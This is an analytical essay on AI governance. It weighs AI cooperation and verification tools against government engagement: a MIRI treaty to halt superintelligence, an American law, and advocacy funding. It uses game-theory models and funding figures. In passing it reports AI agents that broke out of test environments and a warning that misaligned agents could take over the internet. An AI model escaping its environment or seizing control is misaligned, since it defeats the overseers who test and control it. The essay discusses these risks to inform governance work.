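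Governments owned all the bombs covered by the test-ban talks, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models and many of the chips. The Montreal Protocol is closer to the AI case in this respect, since a few large firms made most of the CFCs. But DuPont expected to sell the replacement for CFCs, while a company that agrees to train smaller models has no obvious replacement to sell.

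The largest difference between nuclear and AI agreements may be how much a side gains from being ahead. Neither superpower could have won the Cold War with one secret underground test, and some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were vulnerable. Daley doubts that a race towards a lasting AI monopoly would offer the same basis for restraint. In such a race, one hidden violation could decide the outcome, so an AI agreement would need more political will and better monitoring than the test bans did.

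## Arguments that one approach could be enough on its own

Political will and good monitoring both help an agreement, but some people think enough of one could make up for a lack of the other. One argument is that AI tools could make societies reason and cooperate well enough to avoid disaster. Another is that governments could prevent disaster with a treaty that stops the development of superintelligence. A more modest version of the treaty argument requires only American law, because the leading companies are American.

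An approach is sufficient if it would work without the other, and necessary if nothing would work without it. An approach that is neither can still make the other work better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a lasting agreement is 2% with neither good tools nor determined governments, 5% with good tools alone, 15% with determined governments alone, and 50% with both. Neither approach is sufficient or strictly necessary in this example, but good tools add 35 percentage points when governments are determined and only 3 when they are indifferent. So a tool that achieves little today could still turn out to be important if governments become determined.

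### Tools for a wiser society

*‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* (2025) makes the boldest case for cooperation tools. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Its author, whom commenters call Raymond, starts from three premises.

1. Almost nobody wants the world to end. If people end it anyway, the cause will be poor reasoning, badly steered institutions or a failure to solve collective action problems.
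2. Above some level of reasoning, coordination and steering, which may be high, society could remove most of the risk of destroying itself, perhaps permanently.
3. As AI becomes more capable and more dangerous, it will also make radical improvements in all three possible.

Raymond concludes that improving collective reasoning and coordination should be a core strategy, possibly a higher priority than technical work on aligning AI with human aims. A society that coordinated well enough could put off building dangerous AI for as long as it needed. People can also start building the tools without anyone's permission.

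The first premise is true but proves less than it seems to. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual caution, yet both race without any error in reasoning. The AI companies' leaders agreed in September that development should slow down, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, profit, and President Trump's opposition as the remaining obstacles. Even small steps can fail between companies that share a concern. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models.

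People also differ in what they want. Raymond admits that some would accept a substantial risk of losing control of AI to get medical advances before they or their relatives die. Suppose someone has a 4% chance of dying in each of the next ten years and expects advanced AI to cure whatever would kill them. If AI is delayed by ten years, this person has about a one in three chance of dying before it arrives. If they care mainly about their own survival, they may prefer speed even if it adds ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A good AI mediator could show both sides exactly where they disagree, but it couldn't decide who should give way.

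Commenters objected more to the second premise. One doubted that any level of coordination would be enough forever, since new problems keep arising. Raymond agreed, and described the goal as a tipping point after which society can keep solving problems as they come up. Another commenter feared that the necessary level of coordination might be unacceptable, with people living like drones in a hive. Raymond thought this unlikely because society doesn't need to prevent very many things, though he expected some concentration of power. He had already noted that a dictatorship is the easy way to make a society coherent enough not to destroy itself.

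The most worrying objection came from a commenter who asked what would stop the tools from producing a few factions, each peaceful and well informed internally but hostile to one another. AI developers already belong to two such blocs. If the American labs used AI mediators to settle their differences and China stayed out, the Americans might become better at racing China. Both blocs would have to adopt the tools to avoid this.

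The internet is a test case for the third premise. One commenter thought that someone in 1980 who heard about both the internet and today's language models would have expected more sensible decisions from the internet, which made things both better and worse. Another remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative and blamed the decline on companies like Facebook, which learned that rage keeps people engaged.

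Raymond expects current models to have mixed effects too, unless people steer them. But he thinks the heads of AI labs worry more about doing harm than the heads of social media companies do. Few people control frontier AI, and the tools mainly need to help powerful decision-makers, which is easier than improving everyone's thinking. This is a fair reply, but it also means a handful of refusals would be enough to defeat the plan.

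Raymond concedes that the plan fails if AI progress is very fast. He argued in 2025 that people were using only a small part of what existing models could do, and that Claude 4 might already be good enough for any tool that everybody needs. International coordination and oversight of the labs might require better models, but few people would have to adopt those.

Models have become much better since then, so capability is less of a limit, but there is also less time. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet. Societies rarely adopt anything that quickly, and the consensus tools have not yet been shown to change any decision about frontier AI.

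The claim that cooperation tools could be enough on their own fails where governments have to adopt them. Raymond lists international coordination and democratic oversight as the areas where adoption could be hardest. He also includes international coordination among the areas where a few users would be enough, but if those users are the American and Chinese governments, either can refuse. Engineers can build a mediator without permission, but somebody still has to persuade officials to use it.

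One commenter's defence of existing institutions supports the same conclusion. The commenter argues that the US Federal Reserve will mostly pursue maximum employment and stable prices when told to, within legal and ethical limits, and would consider the alignment problem solved if an equally powerful AI behaved that well. Improving institutions that already accept instructions may be easier than building new ways around them.

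Raymond's claim is more modest than his title. He calls the approach very hard, though not obviously harder than aligning powerful AI, and thinks the two probably complement each other.

### Defences that make cooperation pay

Eric Drexler thinks AI could change what states gain from competing. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he considers two great powers that can each seek either defensive stability or domination.

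| | B seeks stability | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A seeks stability | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | Anywhere from −100 to 100 for each |

Winning is barely better than sharing, because advanced AI could make both sides rich and secure. Drexler argues that informed states that were confident in each other would choose to cooperate. States don't consider cooperating because they think defensive stability is technically impossible. AI could make it possible by designing and building defensive systems on a huge scale and verifying that they are only defensive.

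As it stands, the table is another prisoner's dilemma. If B seeks stability, A gets 95 for doing the same and 100 for seeking domination. If B seeks domination, A loses 100 by holding back and has an uncertain chance if it competes. The defences therefore have to change these payoffs, because it is not enough for states to understand them better.

Suppose that an attempt to dominate a defended rival succeeds with probability s and otherwise leaves both sides with 0. Suppose also that a contest in which both seek domination is worth 0 on average. If p is the probability that B cooperates, A does better by cooperating when

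95p − 100s(1 − p) > 100sp, which means p > 100s/95.

Without defences, s is 1 and no amount of trust is enough for A to cooperate. If half of all attempts would fail, A needs to be about 53% confident that B will cooperate. If nine in ten would fail, 11% is enough. Strong defences therefore turn the dilemma into an assurance game and reduce the trust that cooperation requires. However, unless the defences are perfect, a state that is certain its rival will attack still does better by competing.

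Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. But Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She wants a pact with enforceable brakes to provide that confidence. Drexler's defences would help by limiting what a state loses if its confidence is misplaced.

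It is far from certain that defence can win. Drexler writes that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything". His example, which he admits sounds dystopian, is AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to stop engineered pandemics. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. They add that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have an advantage until the defenders finish their work. Building Drexler's defences would also require more advanced AI than today's, so states would have to get through part of the race without them.

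Drexler names three further obstacles: ignorance of what is possible, military institutions organised around winning, and mistrust. He proposes that a state that understands the opportunity should use diplomacy and warnings to press one that doesn't. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat of punishment and a warning about what will happen anyway. "An arms race could destroy us both" is a warning, and a rival may find it more believable and less provocative than a threat.

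If the rival refuses even after it understands, Drexler expects the first state to step up its military preparations, which the rival might well see as proof that the offer was a trick. Diplomats and generals would have to do this work in any case, so in his argument technology makes cooperation possible, but governments have to bring it about.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, makes the most detailed case for government action. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty based on four premises.

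1. Superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, and even a 10% chance of that is unacceptable.
2. Superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, so a halt has to be global.
3. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor.
4. The United States and China together could persuade or force almost every other country to comply.

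They conclude that a treaty led by those two countries, with strict main rules, would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
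| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site | Banned |
| Research towards superintelligence, or research that would undermine verification | Banned |
| Using existing models, and developing narrow AI such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

The upper limit on computation is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on chips would affect many small companies and university laboratories.

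The research ban is the most controversial rule, but the limits would not last without it. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match the banned training run in about a week. The treaty would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to enforce the research ban. This is more feasible than it sounds because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

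An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty. Members would begin by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out. They would respond to a dangerous project with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed, they could "disrupt, slow, or impede" it by other means. The wording leaves room for cyberattacks or bombing, so the treaty would carry its own risk of war.

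The treaty would depend on a lot of monitoring. Governments would look for existing chips through supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, electricity use and surprise inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at first, though tamper-resistant controls might later let them visit less often. If the tools for checking what chips compute aren't ready, governments can still shut whole data centres down. New tools are therefore not strictly necessary for a halt, but they would let ordinary AI services keep running, so a halt would need less political will.

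The treaty may also no longer be technically sufficient. Scher and colleagues designed it to prevent training, and warned that governments would need more invasive controls on the use of AI once a model could substantially automate AI research. Amodei says this has started to happen. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict what existing models may do as well as what companies may train.

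Scher and colleagues see political will as the main obstacle to a halt because they think governments could carry out the rest. They wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but that leaders who understood the danger would act.

Amodei does not fit this theory well. Scher and colleagues cite his estimate of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and developers can make it safe if they are careful enough. A verified treaty that included China would address the first reason but not the others. He also objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability, since developers' choices can change it.

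American and Chinese officials sound more worried than they did in 2025. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Four days later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". But the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Officials can become much more worried about extinction before they agree to halt AI development.

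In MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments first build an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development) and decide later whether to use it. They think people who disagree about a halt can agree that humanity should be able to stop. MIRI's *Summary* adds that a disaster might create the consensus for a short pause, which would give governments time to prepare a longer one, but that nobody can count on such a warning.

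This plan is attractive because it needs less political will at the start. It still needs quite a lot, since a system that can stop both countries' AI industries gives each government some power over the other's industry, and the monitoring could help an authoritarian government at home. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people.

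Barnett and Scher compare their plan, Off Switch and Halt, with three others: an American national project to win the race, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate each of the other three as carrying a high risk of at least one of four outcomes (loss of control, misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule), and their own plan as carrying a high risk of none. These ratings are their own judgement. They also describe their plan as difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy". A halt would give researchers time, but they would still have to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

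### American law alone

The United States could act without waiting for China. In November, Amodei outlined a possible American law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human direction. He also wants international coordination and chip export controls, so he doesn't claim that the law would be enough. But someone could argue that the law would be enough, because the most capable models are American and slowing their developers would slow the frontier.

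That depends on how far behind everyone else is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. When China's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed.

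Suppose American developers were g months ahead of Chinese developers and both were advancing at the same rate. If a law then cut the American rate to a fraction r of what it was, and Chinese developers carried on as before, the Chinese developers would catch up after g/(1 − r) months.

| American speed under the law | Time until China catches up, 3-month gap | Time until China catches up, 6.5-month gap |
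|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 13 months |
| 80% speed | 15 months | 32.5 months |

A milder slowdown preserves the American lead for longer but delays the frontier less each month. Whatever the size of the slowdown, the total delay by the time China catches up equals the original lead. If the lead is three months and American developers work at 80% speed, China catches up after 15 months, and the frontier has been delayed by three. After that, China sets the pace. Amodei hopes that slowing down would give people a year or two to make AI safer, but an American law can't provide that much time by itself if the lead is only three months.

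The true gap could be larger because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap also varies by subject. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months. Chinese progress might also slow if developers there had fewer new American models to learn from. Even so, none of these estimates is close to a year.

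Chinese developers show little sign of stopping voluntarily. Zhipu is aiming for a "fully self-training" successor, according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea". An American speed limit on self-improvement would not bind either company.

Open weights also weaken American rules against misuse. If a law made American companies block a dangerous capability, criminals could get it from a downloadable model a few months later, and no government could recall the copies. The law would still give defenders those months to fix the weaknesses that the capability exposed.

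American law could do more about accidents. The agents that broke out of their test environments this summer came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a law could require both companies to test more carefully, regardless of what China does. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told the Associated Press that people might judge AI as they judge airlines, by how long it has gone without a crash. The United States could adopt that standard at home without a treaty, and while its companies lead, the standard would cover the most capable systems in the world.

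A small gap makes it easier for China to accept permanent second place, which Salib expects it to reject. If both countries stopped when China was three months behind, China would give up much less than if it were three years behind. But a few months of cheating could then put either country ahead, so they would need to catch violations quickly.

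## Where additional people and money would do more

Neither approach seems to be enough alone, but anyone deciding where to work or donate still has to choose between them. They need to know how much one more person or dollar would add to what others are already doing. That depends on how important the work is and on how many people and how much money it already has.

Suppose government engagement is three times as important as cooperation tools, but six times as many people work on it. If each doubling of a workforce achieves about the same amount, a newcomer's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already there. A newcomer to government engagement would then achieve half as much as a newcomer to cooperation tools. Cooperation tools would be the better choice, unless so few people work on them that nobody has time to train a newcomer.

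### The case for building tools

In March 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argued that far more people should be speeding up AI applications that reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Anyone can start building such an application without permission, but delaying a dangerous technology may require many companies and governments to agree. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) add that hardly anyone objects to useful applications, while attempts to slow AI down make enemies.

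Many teams can also build different tools at the same time without getting in each other's way, whereas campaign groups may all want a meeting with the same committee chair.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. They think people may be able to speed up profitable applications by a few weeks or months at most, but could speed up neglected ones by many months or even years. When AI is advancing quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective capability arrives before or after the danger.

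Suggested projects include collecting training data, writing benchmarks for tasks such as negotiation, persuading AI companies to reserve computing power for the most useful applications, and preparing institutions to adopt cooperation tools.

Forethought proposed that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential risk field should focus on this work now, rising to more than half once the applications become important. The proposal covers much more than cooperation tools, including forecasting, fact-checking and tools against particular dangers, such as automated alignment research, better information security and systems for detecting pandemics.

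In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) more cautiously recommends that perhaps a few hundred more people work on AI for understanding the world and for coordination.

The two proposals are more similar than they seem. If 3,000 people worked on existential risk, Forethought would want 900 of them on useful applications. If those 900 were split equally between understanding the world, coordination and particular dangers, 600 would do the work Qureshi describes and only 300 would build cooperation tools.

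### When a tool arrives in time

Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in month 24, and the tool that protects against it will be ready in month 27. More engineers could finish the tool four months earlier, in month 23. But if governments then need six months to test it, buy it and train staff, it won't protect anyone until month 29.

Now suppose someone prepares those governments in advance, by trying out early versions and settling the contracts, so that adoption takes one month.

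| | Tool is ready | Adoption takes | Tool is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work | Month 27 | 6 months | Month 33 |
| Build it sooner | Month 23 | 6 months | Month 29 |
| Prepare the users | Month 27 | 1 month | Month 28 |
| Do both | Month 23 | 1 month | Month 24 |

Preparation saves more time than faster building, but both are needed to get the tool into use by month 24. Once the engineers have saved their four months, hiring more of them is probably a mistake, because they would have to finish the tool by month 18 to match what preparation achieves.

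A government could get the same result by delaying the dangerous capability for five months. The delay would also mean five more months for every other protective tool, which is a strong argument for government engagement if a delay is achievable.

Long gaps between invention and use are common. Qureshi points out that researchers had proved the technology behind mRNA vaccines in the mid-2000s, but COVID-19 vaccines didn't arrive until late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

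The users of cooperation tools are often government officials, so one person can advance both the tools and government engagement, for example by persuading a foreign ministry to try an AI negotiator on a minor trade dispute. That person may be more useful than another engineer, particularly if the engineer's tool would otherwise have no users.

### Objections to building tools

Companies might build these tools anyway, so extra charitable funding could replace investment the market would have provided. A good AI negotiator could make money by arranging mergers, and traders already want better forecasts. Forethought accepts this but thinks the market may take a year or two to catch up, and the tools could be important during that time.

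The objection applies much less to verification. Few customers want a device that proves a data centre has not broken a treaty, especially while no such treaty exists. People who take the objection seriously should therefore prefer verification to general-purpose AI mediators.

New models could also make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought suggests concentrating on work that will outlast any particular model, such as building good datasets. This advice has become more important since March 2025 because AI has advanced faster. If a programmer spends a year on a negotiation app, the next model may be able to write a better one in a few days. But a new model can't supply records of real negotiations if nobody kept them, and it can't make a ministry trust it.

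Another objection is that building tools will speed up AI in general. Forethought considers negotiation tools peripheral to AI progress. The tools might attract investment by adding to excitement about AI, but they might also draw talented people away from work that matters more to AI progress, so the net effect is probably very small.

Other tools are riskier. Qureshi warns that better forecasting might also improve an AI system's ability to plan, which could help it take power from people. Fact-checking seems safer. Automated alignment research is harder to judge, because methods for automating one kind of research may help automate another. In such cases, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the preparation time people lose.

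Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has raised the broader concern that cooperation helps people deal with problems but also makes many future problems arrive sooner, because human activity causes most of them. For example, AI negotiators that help parties reach a safety agreement could also accelerate the AI race by letting chipmakers and power companies agree on a new data centre in weeks instead of a year.

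Christiano still thinks making cooperation easier can be worthwhile. He believes it has a better balance of benefits and downsides than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than making people's and institutions' beliefs more accurate. That would favour forecasting and fact-checking over negotiation. But accurate beliefs can also make a race more dangerous, as in the models where developers cut more corners when they discover that they are close together.

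Christiano's concern applies most to tools that help everyone make every kind of deal. A device that can only check whether a training run stayed below a limit does little to speed up the economy, which is another reason to prefer verification.

The last and most serious objection is that people may not use the tools. Choosing projects carefully can reduce the other problems, but a rival government can refuse even an excellent tool. Some of the people working on tools should therefore spend their time with the intended users before anyone writes much code.

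### The case for working through governments

A few officials can sometimes make a decision that affects a whole company, so campaigners may need to reach only those officials. When OpenAI wanted to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* describes how two campaign groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, briefed both attorneys general's offices on what was at stake. The attorneys general eventually required several legal controls and safeguards, though they might have done so anyway.

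Opportunities like this can be brief. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB-1047, which would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it seven months later and set up a panel, which recommended transparency and whistleblower protections instead.

Wiener's office and the campaign groups had a placeholder for a new bill, SB-53, by January 2025. They limited it to the largest companies and dropped compulsory outside audits. Newsom's office mostly stayed out of the negotiations until August, and Newsom signed the bill in September. The effort took about 19 months, but SB-53 took about eight because its supporters had already built a coalition and worked out much of the policy.

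Advocates who had waited for the governor to show interest would have had about a month to act. So someone who joins a campaign during a quiet year may contribute more than someone who joins when the issue is in the news, though the earlier contribution will be harder to see.

An extra advocate can also make a large difference by slightly improving a bill's chances at every stage. 80,000 Hours says there are sometimes a dozen opportunities to kill a bill. A bill with a 90% chance of surviving each one has a 28% chance (0.9^12) of becoming law. Raising the chance at each stage to 95% would nearly double that, to 54%.

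There also seems to be too little advocacy. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI safety leaders identified it as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. Dickens reviewed 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities and also found that advocacy and communication aimed at getting policies implemented were neglected.

Campaign groups struggle to hire, partly because AI safety has attracted people who prefer research. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would rather someone met 50 people in Washington than wrote 50 pages.

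Forethought's worry about crowding is reasonable for the few most powerful offices but seems weaker for legislatures as a whole. When lgonza described ControlAI's American work, the group had briefed staff in just over 90 of the 535 congressional offices, which left more than 400 for a newcomer to approach.

A new advocate would need to be good at the work, however. 80,000 Hours warns that a bad meeting can waste a government office's limited time and make its staff less willing to see other campaigners. By contrast, an unsuccessful cooperation tool usually wastes only the time and money spent on it.

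### Todd's priorities

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, lists 11 priorities in *What would actually reduce AI risk*. He looks for work that would help under many different views about AI and that too few people are doing. The table sorts the priorities by the kind of work they mainly require.

| Main kind of work | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Government engagement | A balance of power and an international bargain to share AI's benefits; informing the public and training more people |
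| Government engagement and new tools | Outside testing and tracking of compute; red lines, emergency plans and an off-switch; preparing an international slowdown |
| AI tools | Using AI to help with the other priorities |
| Neither | Alignment and control research; security at AI companies; protection against pandemics; preparing for the world after AGI; improving the list |

AI tools have only one entry on Todd's list, the ninth, though he doesn't say the list is in order of importance. He thinks AI may be the only way to respond quickly enough if progress accelerates. He wants people to secure computing power, access to models and money in advance, so they can use AI for protective work at very short notice.

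His plan for a slowdown needs both cooperation tools and government engagement. He thinks even one extra year could greatly reduce the risk if it came just as AI became able to accelerate its own development. Gaining that year would require ways to verify a pause, a political coalition ready to support one, and China's participation.

Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time on his priorities, compared with more than 100,000 accelerating AI. He considers the shortage of people in government who understand the technology especially pressing. Such officials could write better laws and decide whether a ministry should trust a new tool.

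### Current funding and staff

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has figures for 13 funders as of 1 November. Together they expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. These totals count some money twice because funders give to each other, and the 2025 total leaves out two funders without an annual figure. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, but its figure covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI.

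Nobody publishes a total for cooperation tools or for government engagement. The most relevant figures cover overlapping or much broader kinds of work.

| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint call from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others | Up to $10 million | Research on safety when many AI agents interact |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund prize | $5–20 million | Starting safety inspections between frontier AI companies |
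| GTR AI Safety Fund | €50 million over three to seven years | Many risks, as well as international agreements and verification |
| Astralis Foundation | About $100 million in 2026 | AI safety and governance, including cooperation with China |

The inspection prize is the closest match to a cooperation tool, but a winner would also need to persuade rival companies to let inspectors in. The joint call is a weaker match. Christiano thought improving coordination among existing people and institutions was generally more valuable than related research in which AI agents learn to interact.

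Political spending is mostly missing from Manifund's figures. Public First spent more on a single congressional primary than the joint call will award in total. Including election spending would make government work look very well funded, even though a group that briefs legislators might have only one employee in a country.

Databases of individual grants can't yet solve this problem. *Announcing Trace* describes a database that tracks $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, but some of its figures are rough estimates. It itemises only 9% of the estimated $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that funding for governance rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, but governance includes research as well as advocacy, so advocates may still be short of money.

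Staff numbers also can't show which kind of work is smaller, though both are clearly small. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but that work is neither cooperation tools nor government engagement. In September 2025, Qureshi found only a handful of projects building AI tools for better decisions. ControlAI's British campaign had about three full-time advisers.

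Staffing at funders suggests that people are scarcer than money. The 13 funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, who have to give away an average of around $13 million each this year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people in a round than it planned to.

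Funders are also looking for projects. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its staff have encouraged some organisations to propose bigger plans. In September, Coefficient Giving invited founders to start new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A capable founder who wants to build tools or run a campaign would probably do more at the moment than another donor of ordinary means.

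Small donors can still help where large funders are reluctant. The outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said they closed it partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals and companies and for policy-related work. This is a modest reason to give the next dollar to advocates, if they can find someone good to hire.

### Time, skills and politics

Which projects are worth starting depends on how soon much more powerful AI arrives. If Amodei's September warning of a takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months is right, a new tool that takes six months to adopt has to be ready almost immediately. People would do better to help officials use existing models, write emergency plans and prepare to use powers that governments already have. A new law would probably come too late, since California needed 19 months for one.

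With five years, it makes more sense to develop verification hardware, run trials with both governments and train inspectors. Someone could also work for a legislator for a year or two before moving into advocacy. 80,000 Hours recommends that order because moving from government to advocacy is usually easier than the reverse.

For many people choosing between advocacy and building tools, their own skills will matter more than the average value of either approach. A cryptographer who dislikes meetings, for example, should probably work on verification even if advocacy is more valuable on average. Former legislative staff, lobbyists and journalists are well suited to advocacy if they can work with people who disagree with them and accept slow progress. Building tools suits people who can found a project without much guidance and judge which users need it. Tool projects also need product managers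 and operations staff, so knowing how to program isn't essential.

The invented chances of a lasting agreement are 2% with neither good tools nor determined governments, 5% with good tools alone, 15% with determined governments alone and 50% with both. They also show how the benefit of better tools depends on politics. Let t be the chance that good tools will be ready and q the chance that governments will be determined, and suppose the two are independent. Raising t by one percentage point then adds 0.03 + 0.32q percentage points to the chance of an agreement, while raising q by one point adds 0.13 + 0.32t.

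| Chance that tools will be ready (t) | Chance that governments will be determined (q) | Gain from one more point of t | Gain from one more point of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.09 | 0.32 |

If raising q or t by one point costs the same, tools are the better choice only when q is at least 31 points higher than t. It makes sense to hire advocates when good tools exist but no government wants them, and engineers when governments are willing but lack tools.

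But the costs may differ. If the same money would raise t by twice as much as q, and t is 20%, tools are the better choice when q is above about 21%. A donor who thinks governments are fairly unlikely to act could therefore still reasonably fund tools.

The most useful work also differs by country. The US government has rejected global regulation of AI, so someone in Washington might do more by working on incident reports or testing, which US officials have already agreed to discuss with China. Britain wants independent checks in the Manchester Compact but hasn't said how they would work. An engineer who gave British officials a tested inspection method before the 2027 G20 talks would find them unusually willing to use it.
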